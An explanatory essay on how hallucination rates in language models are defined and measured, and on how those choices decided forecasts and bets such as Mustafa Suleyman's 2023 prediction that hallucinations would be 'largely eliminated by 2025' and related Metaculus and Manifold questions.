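# Defining and measuring "largely eliminated" hallucinations in language models, and how the definition decides forecasting disputes

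## What a hallucination rate is made of

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to look things up, summarise documents and draft reports. The models sometimes present false statements as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and often use the word for statements that a supplied document does not support as well. Companies publish hallucination rates, academics and journalists measure them, and forecasters bet on them. In June 2023 the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Whether he was right depends a good deal on how one computes the rate.

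A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer's software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. Grammar, spelling and the usual format of an answer recur constantly in that text, and the model almost always reproduces them correctly. A particular person's birthday may appear there once or never, but the model can still produce a correctly formatted date, because a date normally follows the words "was born on".

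In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the correct date is in autumn.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes hallucinations. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, expects them to persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of human language at all, rather than to the word-by-word method. The disagreement doesn't affect how hallucinations are counted, since a rate includes errors regardless of their cause.

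### False statements and unsupported ones

The word "hallucination" covers two faults that need different checks. A factual error is a statement that is false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. An unsupported statement is one that the supplied document does not back, whether or not it is true. In another of the paper's examples, an article reports that a company called TechCorp took in $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that the company "exceeded" expectations. A reader can find that fault by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything else about TechCorp. If the summary added the correct date of a merger that the article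 never mentions, that statement would be true but still unsupported.

The document-based sense is older. Liu and colleagues recount that machine translation researchers first used the word for output that had nothing to do with the source sentence, and that summarisation researchers then applied it to passages the document didn't support, whether or not they were true. As models became more capable, the meaning widened to falsehood in general. The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

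Other writers make much the same distinction under different names. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates "factuality" from "faithfulness" hallucinations, while *HAD* (2025), a paper on detection software, combines both in one definition. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists these inconsistent definitions among the significant obstacles to testing models on standard sets of questions (benchmarking). The broad definition covers both faults. Under it, a hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact and that is either false or not supported by the supplied source. Anyone who reports a rate therefore has to specify which of the two faults it counts.

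### The fraction and the choices behind it

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations, counted in a stated unit, divided by a stated total. Seven choices determine what the rate means: the system, the questions, the unit, how abstentions are treated, how serious an error must be to count, the grader, and the date.

The same model can run on its own or inside a product that searches the web before answering, so a definition needs to specify which system is being measured. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year without searching the web. A search might well have turned up the right answer, but searching can also introduce errors. Shao describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary in its search results, presented an April Fools' story about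 microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A grader who checked that statement only against the web page behind it would have passed it, even though it was false.

A hallucination rate also depends on the questions, because it is an average over whatever set the tester chose and models do not fail evenly. Models almost never misspell a word, yet DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. At the favourable end, Shao cites a study of scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus, in which only 0.6 percent of the academic references that ChatGPT supplied were invented, though Shao calls the evidence episodic. A tester who asks for obscure birthdays and one who samples users' everyday requests will get very different rates from the same model without either making a mistake.

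A claim-level hallucination rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong, and a response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. Liu and colleagues split the TechCorp summary into three claims, two of them false, and the Murakami answer into two, one of them false. Three of the five claims are false, so the claim-level rate is 60 percent, but the response-level rate is 100 percent because both answers contain an error. The gap between the two rates grows with the length of the answers. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 2 percent and *n* = 20, that is about 33 percent. Real errors probably cluster, since one false premise tends to lead to others, and this would lower the response-level rate. Even so, a model that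 gets 98 claims out of 100 right can make an error in a large share of its long answers. Liu and colleagues also point out that how to split an answer into claims is a design choice, and they warn, for example, against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true".

Abstentions, replies in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, cause the most trouble. In an invented example, a model taking a 100-question test gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and abstains 20 times. The wrong answers are 20 percent of all questions, 25 percent of the 80 the model attempted, and 50 percent of the 40 it did not answer correctly. All three figures are accurate, and people can call any of them the hallucination rate. The table compares this model with three others, also invented.

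| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| The same model, guessing instead of abstaining | 65 | 35 | 0 | 35% | 35% | 100% |
| A very accurate model that never abstains | 98 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

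Dividing errors by all questions favors models that abstain. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues remark, but it is useless. Dividing by attempted answers gives a rate closer to what a user needs when deciding whether to trust an answer. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly measures how often a model bluffs when it does not give the right answer. This rate does not show how often a user will meet a falsehood, and the very accurate model scores 100 percent on it. The second row also illustrates a complaint that Kalai and colleagues make about most existing tests, which award a point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. On such a test the guessing model wins by 65 to 60, although it gives 15 more false answers.

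A hallucination rate depends on how serious an error must be to count. Suppose one answer puts a composer's death a year too early and another gets a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten. Each contains one false claim, but a tester may count both or only the dose. If 30 answers in 100 contain some error and 4 contain a dangerous one, the response-level rate is 30 percent if every error counts and 4 percent if only dangerous ones do. Shao notes that tolerance for error varies by domain, so there is probably no single right threshold.

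A grader, either a person or another language model, then has to decide which claims are false, and both kinds make mistakes. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's claims are false, and that the grader catches nine in ten of those but also flags 3 percent of the true claims. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.7 percent. That is more than double the real rate, and most of the flagged claims are true. For a model whose real rate is 30 percent, the same grader would produce a measured rate of 29.1 percent, which is nearly right. So the quality of the grader matters more as models improve. Graders also need a rule for claims that nobody can check. When a model invents a population of two million for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, Liu and colleagues mark the claim "unknown" and do not count it as false, though a stricter grader would.

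A hallucination rate needs a date because companies change the model behind a product and keep the product's name. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the dissertation in May 2025, it ran on GPT-4o. By August OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it described as "significantly less likely to hallucinate", so a rate for "ChatGPT in 2025" could refer to either model.

Besides the seven choices needed to measure a hallucination rate, a forecaster must choose an error threshold, the rate at or below which a prediction of reliability counts as fulfilled. With a threshold of 20 percent, the first model in the table passes if one divides its errors by all questions and fails if one divides the same errors by attempted answers. A threshold can also be relative, as when someone predicts a given improvement over an earlier system, the reference model. Liu and colleagues ask what is being measured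 when someone claims that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%." A cut of that size turns a rate of 50 percent into 30 and a rate of 5 percent into 3, so models that meet the same relative threshold can differ greatly in reliability.

### Questions that someone has to settle

Many predictions don't state a threshold. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades running forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score people's predictions of events. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, reported that people take "could" and "might" to mean anything from a probability of about 10 percent to about 85 percent. A columnist who writes that something could happen has therefore committed to almost nothing. Forecasters in tournaments must give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within fixed periods.

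A forecasting question puts that demand into a standard form. It asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, and forecasters reply with a probability. Metaculus, an online platform, collects and scores such forecasts from thousands of people. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI forecasters, the criteria specify the exact event, the source of measurement and the date. The resolver is the person, body or program that applies the rules. In *CruxBench* (2026), the resolver is a language model instructed to mark a question unresolvable if its criteria are ambiguous or contradictory.

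A loosely worded question can be hard to resolve even when the facts are known. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for less than $100. It was unclear who had won. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away, which left open whether it was a restaurant, whether it was selling anything, and whether it did so regularly. An arbiter decided the bet but was not certain afterwards that the ruling was correct.

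Decision analysis, which applies probability to practical choices, has a test for catching such trouble in advance. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, calls it the clarity test, also known as the clairvoyance test. It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact that anyone could ever establish, past or future, but exercises no judgment. A question passes if she can settle it without asking what its words mean. "Will Waymo expand to London?", an example from FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, fails because "expand" could mean that the driverless taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries its first paying passenger, and these events may be months apart.

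A question can pass the test and still fail to measure what it was meant to measure. Gil describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, which accepted confirmation only from the US Department of Defense. A clairvoyant would have found those rules clear, but the contract settled as "no" because the department declined to confirm a launch that had taken place. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue more generally that question writers often have to trade relevance against rigorous resolution, and they recommend asking some questions that favor each.

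Even if the clairvoyant knows every reply that every language model gave in 2025 and every false claim in those replies, she still cannot say whether hallucinations were "largely eliminated" by 2025. She would first need to know whether true but unsupported statements count, whether to look at bare models or products with search, whether to use everyday requests or hard ones, whether to count claims or whole answers, and how to treat abstentions and trivial slips. She would also need to know whether "by 2025" means the first day of that year or the last, and how many errors "largely" allows. An ordinary resolver would need all of this and also a grader to identify the false claims.

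## The 2023 prediction and its 20 percent definition

In June 2023 Suleyman, who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, posted his prediction on Twitter (now X). He added that largely eliminating hallucinations would be "a big deal", with implications "far more profound" than the threat from the errors models were making at the time. *AI gets accurate*, by Gordon Crovitz, retells the exchange that followed. Crovitz is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, and he cited the exchange to support his own forecast that in 2024 models would begin to stop making things up.

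Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied to Suleyman, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long criticised language models, then wrote that he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and heard nothing, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double it. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former senior Google executive who had founded the search engine Neeva, asked Suleyman to elaborate and cite relevant papers. Ramaswamy argued that a model's output is only as good as its input, which is an internet full of false claims. Crovitz quotes no answer from Suleyman.

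Marcus later returned to the thread and told readers to look at the "fine print". He wrote that he had offered to bet on the claim and that Suleyman had "defined 'largely eliminated' as model still goofs 20% of the time(!)".

The 20 percent figure therefore rests on Marcus's report. Marcus had earlier complained of Suleyman's silence, so Suleyman must have answered him eventually, but only Marcus's version of the answer has come to light. That version is an opponent's paraphrase, shortened to fit in a post, and it may omit conditions that Suleyman attached. For example, Suleyman could have given 20 percent as the worst result he would still call a success, or as the rate he expected.

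In the posts that Crovitz quotes, Marcus objects that an error rate of 20 percent is far too high, but he does not predict that models will still exceed it in 2025. The two men may have expected much the same future and disagreed about what to call it, in which case they had little to bet on. Suppose Marcus had put the chance of nearly error-free models by the deadline at 10 percent, and the chance of models with an error rate below 20 percent at 70 percent. If he bet $25,000 at even odds against nearly error-free models, his expected gain would be 0.9 × 25,000 − 0.1 × 25,000, or $20,000. If he bet the same sum against models with an error rate below 20 percent, his expected loss would be $10,000. Crovitz calls the exchange a "proposed bet" and does not mention that anyone accepted.

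### Twenty percent of what

"20% of the time" could mean 20 percent of claims, of all answers, or of the answers a model attempts. It could also be a misreported relative threshold. If someone predicted that four fifths of hallucinations would disappear, 20 percent of them would remain, and a listener could easily mistake that for a 20 percent error rate. Marcus's wording makes this reading less likely, but nobody can rule it out without Suleyman's own words.

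The table applies four readings to an invented test of 1,000 questions. Every answer makes ten factual claims, and errors are independent. The relative reading uses a reference model that made a false claim in 30 percent of its answers.

| Reading of the threshold | Answers with a false claim | False claims in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of claims are false | 893 | 2,000 |
| 20 percent of answers contain a false claim | 200 | 221 |
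| 20 percent of attempted answers contain a false claim, and the model abstains on 400 questions | 120 | 132 |
| Answers with a false claim are a fifth as common as in the reference model | 60 | 62 |

A model that just meets the claim-level threshold makes about 32 times as many false claims as one that just meets the relative threshold, and almost nine in ten of its answers contain at least one.

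Marcus's verbs are also ambiguous. He reports that the model "goofs" 20 percent of the time, and a few lines later he complains about providers who "make stuff up" 20 percent of the time. A model that adds two numbers wrongly has goofed, but most people wouldn't say it made something up. A tester who counts every mistake will report a higher rate than one who counts only invented facts.

Whether a 20 percent error rate counts as "largely eliminated" also depends on the starting rate, which varies with the questions asked. Crovitz reports that in 2023 his colleagues at NewsGuard prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with a sample of significant falsehoods from the company's database, and the models spread the falsehoods between 80 and 98 percent of the time. Getting down to 20 percent on those prompts would have meant eliminating at least three quarters of the errors, which many people would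 accept as "largely". But the testers had chosen the prompts to see whether the models would repeat falsehoods, and everyday requests surely produced far fewer errors. If models were already wrong in only 15 percent of answers to some set of ordinary questions, the forecast was true for those questions on the day Suleyman posted it. If they were wrong in 25 percent, only one error in five had to disappear for the forecast to come true.

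The grader can also decide the result when a model is close to the threshold. If a model errs in 17 percent of its answers, and a strict grader catches 90 percent of the bad answers but wrongly flags 6 percent of the good ones, the measured rate is 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.06, or 20.3 percent, and the model fails. If another model errs in 25 percent of its answers, and a lenient grader catches 75 percent of the bad answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, the measured rate is 19.5 percent, and the model passes.

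Suleyman gave the industry about 18 months if "by 2025" means before January 2025, or about 30 if it means by the end of that year. The earlier deadline is the literal reading, though people who name a year as a deadline often mean to include it. Models changed a good deal during 2025, and GPT-5, for instance, counts as evidence only under the later deadline. Suleyman also didn't specify whether the threshold applied to the best model or to the ordinary ones that most people use.

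Even with all of this settled, the choice of threshold can change a result greatly. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before an AI system's success rate drops to a given level. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50 percent success rate and about 3 hours for 80 percent, using the same tasks. Lowering the permitted failure rate from 50 percent to 20 therefore shortens the task by at least four fifths. The real gap may be wider, since METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model can fail a task without stating anything false, so these are not hallucination rates, but a 20 percent failure rate is the stricter of METR's two standards, while Marcus thought a 20 percent hallucination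 rate scandalously lax.

### Where one error in five is tolerable

Marcus objected to the threshold, arguing that providers of news, biography and medical information cannot be allowed to invent things a fifth of the time. If that was the best the large technology companies could do, he wrote, the law should hold them responsible for their errors. In these fields a reader usually asks because she does not know the answer, and a false date of death or a false side effect looks exactly like a true one. She would have to look everything up again, so she would gain nothing by using the model.

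The case for a loose threshold rests on uses in which people check the model's output. Raza Habib, co-founder of Humanloop, a London company that worked on training language models, made this case at a conference in April 2024 (Royle 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). He pointed out that designers are used to building products that tolerate faults. Google's search engine gave users a ranked list of links to judge for themselves, and the AI search engine Perplexity had begun to attach citations. Habib thought models could be useful without hallucinations being solved. He even wanted some hallucinations, because to create new knowledge a model has to propose strange ideas that somebody can then filter.

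Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, went further. He told O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*, that hallucinations were "an added bonus" for his customers because the models came up with angles they would never have thought of. Orlick and Habib both had products to sell, but even Marcus, who did not, concedes part of the point. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, a May 2025 report by the news agency AFP, he calls language models very useful for coding and brainstorming, where occasional errors matter little.

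Suppose a marketing writer needs a paragraph of background on a product. Writing it herself takes 15 minutes. Asking a model takes one minute and checking the result takes three, and if the paragraph is wrong, she throws it away and writes her own. With an error rate of 20 percent, her expected time is 1 + 3 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 minutes, so the model saves her 8 minutes on average. It would save her time at any error rate below 11/15, or about 73 percent.

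Suppose a company uses the same model to answer patients' questions about drug doses. Each answer saves $5 of a pharmacist's time. The patients act on the answers without checking them, and a wrong answer costs $500 on average, because most do no harm but a few put somebody in hospital. With an error rate of 20 percent, the expected damage is 0.2 × $500, or $100 per answer, against a saving of $5. The service breaks even at an error rate of 1 percent. When nobody checks the answers, the highest tolerable error rate is the saving per answer divided by the average cost of an error.

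The best argument for taking Suleyman's threshold seriously is that the marketing writer gets most of the benefit well before hallucinations become rare. Using the same numbers, if the error rate had started at 60 percent, her expected time would have been 13 minutes, and the model would have saved her only 2. A fall to 20 percent quadruples her saving, and a further fall to 2 percent would add less than 3 minutes. The dosage service loses $295 per answer at 60 percent and $95 at 20 percent, and its owners should shut it down in either case.

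This assumes that the writer catches every error, which is doubtful. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that even if developers make models right more often, the remaining failures will probably be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them. If readers miss one error in ten when 20 percent of answers are wrong, but four in ten when 5 percent are, two wrong answers in every hundred get past them at either rate. Bender offered no measurements, but if she is right, a large fall in the hallucination rate could leave users hardly any safer. Careful checking also takes effort, and people may well stop doing it when they find a system right most of the time.

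The error rate a company will tolerate depends largely on who pays for the errors. Royle recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, who in 2022 bought a full-price Air Canada ticket to his grandmother's funeral because the airline's chatbot had told him he could claim part of the fare back afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because the chatbot was wrong, and was ordered to compensate him. A spokesperson told Royle that the chatbot predated generative AI, so the case isn't evidence about the error rate of language models, but it does illustrate the rule Marcus was asking for. A company that has to pay for false statements has much more reason to work out which error rate it can afford than one whose customers bear the loss, and for some products it will find that 20 percent is ruinous.

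### Three more forecasts without a measure

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar prediction to Suleyman's in the same month. He was speaking in New Delhi at the institute where the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler teaches. Bagler had been using AI systems, including a precursor of ChatGPT, to invent South Asian recipes, and a single hallucinated ingredient can spoil a dish. When Bagler asked him about the problem, Altman replied, as quoted by O'Brien, that OpenAI would get hallucinations "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these".

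Altman told the audience in New Delhi that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth, but he predicted that hallucinations would be in a "much, much better place" by a deadline that fell between December 2024 and June 2025. He didn't specify a reference model or an amount of improvement, so an optimist could declare the prediction met after almost any progress. He also predicted that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations by then, which is easier to check, and he was wrong. AFP called them AI's "most persistent problem" in May 2025, and OpenAI's own researchers published a paper on why models hallucinate later that year. However, people can keep talking about a fault after it becomes much rarer, especially when they rely on the product more.

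Habib was more definite about the mechanism. At the 2024 conference he said he was optimistic that developers could solve the problem and, when pressed for a date, answered "Within a year", which means by April 2025. He based his optimism on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. According to Habib, models are surprisingly well calibrated before developers fine-tune them on human preferences, and the fine-tuning undoes this, so developers would only have to preserve the calibration that models already had.

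Calibration would let a model identify its doubtful answers and abstain from giving them, but it wouldn't add to the model's knowledge. A perfectly calibrated model that replies only when its confidence is at least 80 percent will be wrong in at most 20 percent of its attempted answers in the long run, which satisfies one reading of Suleyman's definition. It might decline half of all questions to reach that error rate, and Habib did not specify whether such a model would count as a solution. It is also unclear what had to happen within the year. A laboratory might know how to solve the problem by April 2025 but need much longer to put the solution into a product.

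Marcus told AFP that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet him "any amount of money" that hallucinations would go away in three months. Marcus said he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. The Star does not include Hoffman's side, and Marcus was recalling a conversation from about two years earlier. If Hoffman did say it, his forecast needs less interpretation than Suleyman's, because "go away" leaves little room for any remaining hallucinations. In August 2023 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that she knew of no model free of hallucination and that there would always be "some rate" of error. Even if Hoffman made the offer on the last day of 2023, the three months ended in March 2024, and Habib was still explaining a few weeks later how the problem might be solved.

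### How commentators graded Suleyman

Marcus predicted that in 2025 hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI". His forecast has no threshold either, and it doesn't strictly contradict Suleyman's. If models had been wrong in 15 percent of their answers at the end of 2025, Suleyman could have claimed success under the 20 percent definition, and Marcus could reasonably have said that so many errors confirmed his own forecast.

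In a post reviewing 2025 and giving his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 had been underwhelming and "didn't solve hallucinations". He gave no error rate and did not name Suleyman. "Solve" is a stricter standard than "largely eliminate", and much stricter than the definition he had reported in 2023.

Marcus returned to Suleyman a few months later, after Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, told the *Financial Times* that AI would take over white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. UTS (2026) dates that interview to February 2026. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus responded by looking at Suleyman's record, and wrote that as far as he knew hallucinations were "still a serious problem". As evidence, he cited Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which lawyers had been caught out by hallucinations. It had grown to 914 cases, from 112 when Marcus wrote about it less than a year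 earlier.

The growth in cases is good evidence that hallucinations were still doing damage, and the lawyers involved are unlikely to have considered them largely eliminated. But the number of cases does not show how often models gave false answers. If lawyers had come to use language models eight times as often, an unchanged error rate would have produced about the same growth. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented material, so cases could rise eightfold even if the share of false answers fell by half. Marcus's post gives no hallucination rate and does not return to the 20 percent definition.

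Forecasts with a number are much easier to grade. In her annual review, *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor assesses a selection of forecasts that came due that year. Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations is not among them. One anonymous forecaster had predicted a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of the year. Taylor marks this false in a single line because the highest score was 37.2 percent. She needs more judgment for a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. She calls it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Someone who accepted that measure might have judged the forecast true.

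Taylor thinks it especially important to operationalise predictions by tying them to something observable. Her collection of newer forecasts includes an example that does this without a number. Two people have bet $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any "interesting" mathematical research by the end of 2030. Although "interesting" is as vague as "largely", they have named a third person whose opinion will settle the bet.

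She also lists Suleyman's 2025 prediction that AI systems able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" would basically exist by the end of 2026. He gave no success rate. In the same collection, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to manage two-week tasks on METR's tests, or similar ones, with 50 percent reliability around the start of 2028.

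## Forecasting questions on Metaculus and Manifold

On 12 June 2023, the same month as Suleyman's prediction, Metaculus opened two questions about OpenAI improving on GPT-4, then its best model. The first was whether, by 30 June 2025, OpenAI would release a product that hallucinated five times less than GPT-4 had at its release. The second was when OpenAI would release an AI that "significantly improves" on GPT-4's factual accuracy. Metaculus resolved the first question as No and the second to a date in May 2024.

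Metaculus combines its members' probabilities into a community forecast that gives recent entries more weight. The community forecast for *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) was 80 percent on 22 December 2024, about six months before the deadline. It finished at 10 percent, which looks like a good forecast, with 65 people taking part. Members don't have to explain their forecasts, so the reason for the fall is uncertain, but the most likely one is that the deadline was getting close and no model had shown a fivefold improvement.

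The community's score for the whole period shows that the high figure was not just a brief rise. Metaculus's baseline score is the average of 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) over the life of the question, where *p* is the probability that forecasters give to the outcome that occurs. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0, and someone who is always certain and right gets 100. The community got −85.7, the same score it would have got by giving Yes a probability of about 72 percent throughout. One outcome can't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a probability of 72 percent fail to happen more than a quarter of the time. But for most of two years they expected a large relative improvement, and Metaculus ruled that it had not arrived.

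Two Metaculus members, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), wrote the second question, *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* Forecasters were too pessimistic about it. On 8 August 2024, Metaculus resolved it to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which is presumably the model that qualified. The final median forecast was 16 November 2024, and the 49 forecasters gave only a one-in-four chance to any date before 7 July. Anyone could try GPT-4o in the 12 weeks between the announcement and the ruling, but forecasters could not be sure that the event they were predicting had already happened.

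The available copies of both pages leave out the resolution criteria and the comments, so it is unclear which test Metaculus relied on in either case, how large an improvement counted as significant, and whether anyone measured the fivefold reduction. Going by the titles alone, the two results are compatible, and in the summer of 2025 an optimist could have cited one and a sceptic the other. If GPT-4 hallucinated in 30 percent of its answers to some set of questions and a later model did so in 15 percent, the later model would be significantly more accurate, but a fivefold reduction would require a rate of 6 percent or lower.

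### What a relative threshold needs

"Five times less" presumably means a fifth of the original rate, an 80 percent reduction. To check it, a resolver needs rates for the reference model and the new one, from the same test and the same grader. This is easy to arrange when someone writes the question but much harder two years later.

The reference model has to be GPT-4 as it was at release, because the Metaculus title specifies that version. Companies eventually withdraw old versions, after which nobody can run new tests on them and the resolver has to use whatever results people recorded at the time. OpenAI published some in its report on GPT-4's testing and risks, which a trader quotes in the comments on *AI honesty #1*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold. According to the report, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain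 hallucinations, which are false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones, which go against supplied material.

A lead in percentage points isn't enough to calculate a reference rate. If GPT-3.5 avoided open-domain hallucinations 60 percent of the time, GPT-4 avoided them 79 percent of the time, and its error rate was 21 percent. If GPT-3.5 avoided them 80 percent of the time, GPT-4 avoided them 99 percent of the time, and its error rate was 1 percent. A successor that hallucinated five times less would need an error rate of 4.2 percent in the first case and 0.2 percent in the second.

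The choice of test matters just as much. *User Says*, a newsletter post about choosing a model that doesn't make things up, compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o on two tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made 45 percent fewer such errors, but GPT-5 barely beat GPT-4o on the software company Vectara's test of document summaries. A forecast of at least a 40 percent cut would be right on OpenAI's test and wrong on Vectara's. (Even a 45 percent cut is only a 1.8-fold improvement, and GPT-5 came out a few weeks after the Metaculus deadline.) Vectara also replaced its test with a new version after nearly two years, so a question tied to the old version could have lost its measure before it closed.

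Grading errors distort a ratio of two hallucination rates more than they distort a single rate. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of the answers that contain hallucinations and wrongly flags 3 percent of the sound ones. If the reference model hallucinates in 20 percent of its answers, its measured rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 20.4 percent. A new model with a real rate of 4 percent is five times better, but its measured rate is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.03, or about 6.5 percent, which is only 3.1 times better. If the reference model's real rate were 10 percent, its measured rate would be 11.7 percent. A model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 3 percent because of false alarms. That is only 3.9 times better, so no model could pass a test that required a fivefold improvement under this grader.

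Random variation also makes these questions harder to resolve when errors become rare. On a test of 500 questions, an old model with a true error rate of 20 percent and a new one with a rate of 4 percent would make about 100 and 20 errors. The ratio is five, but because the new model makes so few errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly three to eight. A resolver would need a test several times as long to distinguish a fivefold improvement from a fourfold one.

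Metaculus has rules that should prevent some of these problems. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* asks question writers to name sources that will still exist when the question resolves, and to include fall-back criteria in case a source stops publishing. The site also rejects most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Nobody can run two models through a hallucination test and check the answers in that time, so a question like the fivefold one depends on someone else publishing the comparison. If nobody does, the administrators will probably have to resolve it as No even if a qualifying model exists.

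The word "product" in the title makes the fivefold question's threshold easier to meet than it first appears, because a product can search the web. A system from 2025 could beat GPT-4's original rate largely by looking things up. Whether that counts as progress in language models is debatable, but users would notice the improvement. Traders on Manifold argued about the same point.

### Manifold's "fixed problem" markets

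On Manifold, anyone can create a market on a future event, and other users trade shares in it with play money called mana. A Yes share pays one mana if the answer is Yes, so a price of 0.40 mana corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. The market's creator normally decides the answer.

One creator opened markets for 2025 and 2028 on whether hallucinations would be a "fixed problem". "Fixed" is about as vague as "largely eliminated". He first clarified that he would settle on No if he could copy a prompt that elicited a hallucination, and later that he was willing to settle on Yes if a reputable report found a 95 percent reduction in hallucinations. He also ruled that the whole product counts, rather than the model alone.

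A 95 percent reduction leaves one in every 20 hallucinations, a quarter as many as the fivefold reduction in the Metaculus question. The table applies the different rules to three invented systems. The reference model hallucinates in 30 percent of its answers to the same questions.

| System | Answers with a hallucination | Reduction | At most 20% of answers | Five times less | 95% reduction | No prompt elicits a hallucination |
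|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with web search | 1.5% | 95% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The same model without search | 5% | 83% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A weaker model without search | 12% | 60% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three satisfy one reading of the definition that Marcus attributed to Suleyman. If the creator applied his rules literally, he could justify either verdict on the product in the first row. A reputable report could confirm the 95 percent reduction, and somebody could also send him a prompt that made the product invent a quotation. He could avoid the contradiction by letting the report override the prompt, but then the prompt rule would matter only when no report existed.

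Neither rule would apply if, for example, a company released a very reliable product in the last week of the year, before anyone had found a prompt that breaks it or published a comparison with an older model. The creator would then have to go by his own impression. How he settled the 2025 market is unconfirmed.

His ruling on products determines how to treat the first two systems, which contain the same model. A trader who believes that search will solve the problem should buy Yes under this ruling, but not if only the bare model counts. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* (the spelling is the creator's) uses the opposite rule for one item, Marcus's claim that "pure LLMs will still hallucinate". Marcus allows that alternative architectures may do better. In March 2026 traders put the probability of his claim at 67 percent. A trader could reasonably bet on Marcus's claim and also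 bet that products will have fixed the problem.

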